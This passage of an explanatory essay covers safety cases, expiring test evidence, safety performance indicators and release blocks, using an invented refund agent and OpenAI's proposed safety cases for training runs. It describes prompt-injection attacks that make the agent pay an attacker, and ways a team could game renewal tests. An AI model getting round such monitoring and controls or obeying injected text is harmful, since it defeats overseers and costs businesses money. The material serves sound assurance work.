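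An authorisation can't outlast its evidence. If a permission for automatic refunds relies on one result that expires on 31 March 2027 and another that expires on 30 June, the permission has to end by 31 March. Srivastava also suggests a maximum of 90 days for systems in his highest monitoring tier and up to a year for lower ones. A system has no permission to run once its authorisation expires. However, an expiry date is optional in his evidence records. A result with only a review date doesn't limit the authorisation, so a team could avoid the rule by leaving the expiry date blank.

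### Safety cases

The shop's table shows which results support which rules, but not why. A safety case, a structured argument like the one Google DeepMind made about scheming, adds the reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument gives the reason to infer the claim from the evidence.

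For the refund limit, the claim is that the agent never pays out more than 100 euros. The evidence is the server test and a code review. The argument is that every payment goes through the server, which rejects larger amounts whatever the model requests. This assumes that the agent has no tool that bypasses the server, such as one for store credit. Writing the argument down makes that assumption visible, which the table does not.

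A case can have all three parts and still be weak. Lee and colleagues give the example of inferring that a new language model is safe because it does as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models. They acknowledge that this kind of inductive reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour and depends on how representative the tests are.

Updates can invalidate the evidence in a safety case, so one paper proposes a "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable outline for a case that the team revises with the system. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The table applies the outline to the shop's new model.

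| Part of the pattern | What it has to show | In the web shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Change control | The update followed a formal procedure, with a way to undo it | The team can return to the March model while the provider serves it |
| Comparison | No statistically significant decline from the previous version or an alternative system | Injections rose from 6 to 15 of 300, which is significant in the paired test |
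| Continuous measurement | Safety performance indicators stay within limits set in advance | Over-limit requests per week stay below an alarm level |
| Records | Someone revalidated and approved the updated case | The head of payments signs it |

The comparison favors small tests, because a team that runs 30 attempts is less likely to find a significant decline than one that runs 300. Lee and colleagues use a better criterion in another pattern, for systems that replace human judgement. The team must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is worse by no more than a margin set in advance, which is harder to do with a small test. The shop's results are compatible with a rise of about 5 percentage points, so the new model would fail a 2-point margin.

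Nobody has tried the continuous-evolution pattern in the paper. The case study applies the other pattern to an AI system that replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and a human disagreed 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans.

### Indicators that a claim is failing

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to respond. A change in an ordinary metric, such as the average length of a conversation, does not falsify a claim or require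 a response.

Suppose the shop's safety case includes the claim that the agent rarely requests refunds above the limit. With the old model, customers' conversations produced about one such request a week, so the team sets an alarm for four or more in a week. If the average rises to nine after an update, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off in the first week. The server still rejects every such request and the shop loses no money, but the team knows that the claim has failed. The team can then use the chain to find which results relied on that claim. Here it is the test of 300 attempts through the agent, whose clean result depended partly on how rarely the old model made such requests.

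The signal is less definite than Ratiu and colleagues' definition implies, because the alarm will go off by chance about once a year even if the average stays at one a week.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens. For the shop, completed over-limit refunds are a lagging indicator and rejected requests are a leading one. The standard does not let engineers rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires them to record which configuration each measurement came from and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators.

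When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response depends on the risk. A vehicle company might lower the maximum speed, keep its cars out of certain areas or take its fleet off the road. The shop could lower the refund limit, require approval or switch the agent off.

A claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal. If hidden text makes the agent send a 40-euro refund to an attacker's account, the number of over-limit requests doesn't change. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest indicators that check the other indicators. One records every loss that came without warning from the lower-level measurements, because each such loss reveals a gap in the set. They describe this as initial work and acknowledge that a warning may come too late to act on. That problem could be worse for an agent that completes a payment within seconds.

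### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

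A training run changes the model continually, so a case written beforehand can't rely only on tests of the model as it was. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the guidelines for a Chinese financial news site, the documentation also has to cover the isolation of the training environment and live monitoring. The report describes several ways to challenge the case or stop a run:

- A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
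- Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all related runs takes effect.

Under the plan in the last item, new information can remove the support for a safety case before any scheduled review, much as it can for a test result under R-BED. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

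In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries partly because they rely on listed risks. The shop's chain has the same weakness, because it can't link a rule to a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Should expired evidence block a release?

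A team can build the links between results and policies into its release software, so that it blocks a new version while a result that version depends on is out of date. The main advantage is that this doesn't rely on staff checking a register, where they can ignore an expired date for months, especially when other work seems more urgent. To release the new version, someone has to renew the evidence or ask a named person for an exception.

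The easiest way to satisfy the block may be a shallow re-run. Requiring the upper bound to stay below 5% gives some protection, because 30 attempts are too few to meet it. But 59 attempts without a success are enough, and a team in a hurry could choose 59 old attacks that the agent is known to resist, which would cost less than 6 euros at 10 cents an attempt. The software can also require a minimum number of scenarios, some new attacks, and a record of every run so that nobody can repeat the test until it passes, but it can't judge whether the new attacks are any good.

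The block can also delay urgent repairs. Suppose a bug lets customers collect the same refund twice, and the shop's injection result expired the night before. The repair has to wait about six hours for the injection test. Meanwhile, the faulty version stays in service, even though its result has expired too, because the block only stops new releases. The shop could switch the agent off when a result expires, but then a missed test would leave customers without service.

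Srivastava leaves the decision to people. He allows exceptions to his rules if someone records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. An exception never changes the status of the evidence. The head of payments could release the repair that night under a two-day exception, but the injection claim would stay unresolved. The shop should also count its exceptions, since a block that staff override every week provides little protection.

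Srivastava reports no trial of such a block. He says he has not tested what keeping the records would cost, or whether his rules would stop decisions that experts consider unsupported without also stopping many they consider sound.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive enforced stops can be, although security standards and alerts prompted them rather than expired results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had upgraded their environments, with considerable costs and delays. Staff were also expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

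OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the upgraded environments. The shop would need to give its tests similar priority, because the team couldn't renew the evidence if a block also stopped the tests.
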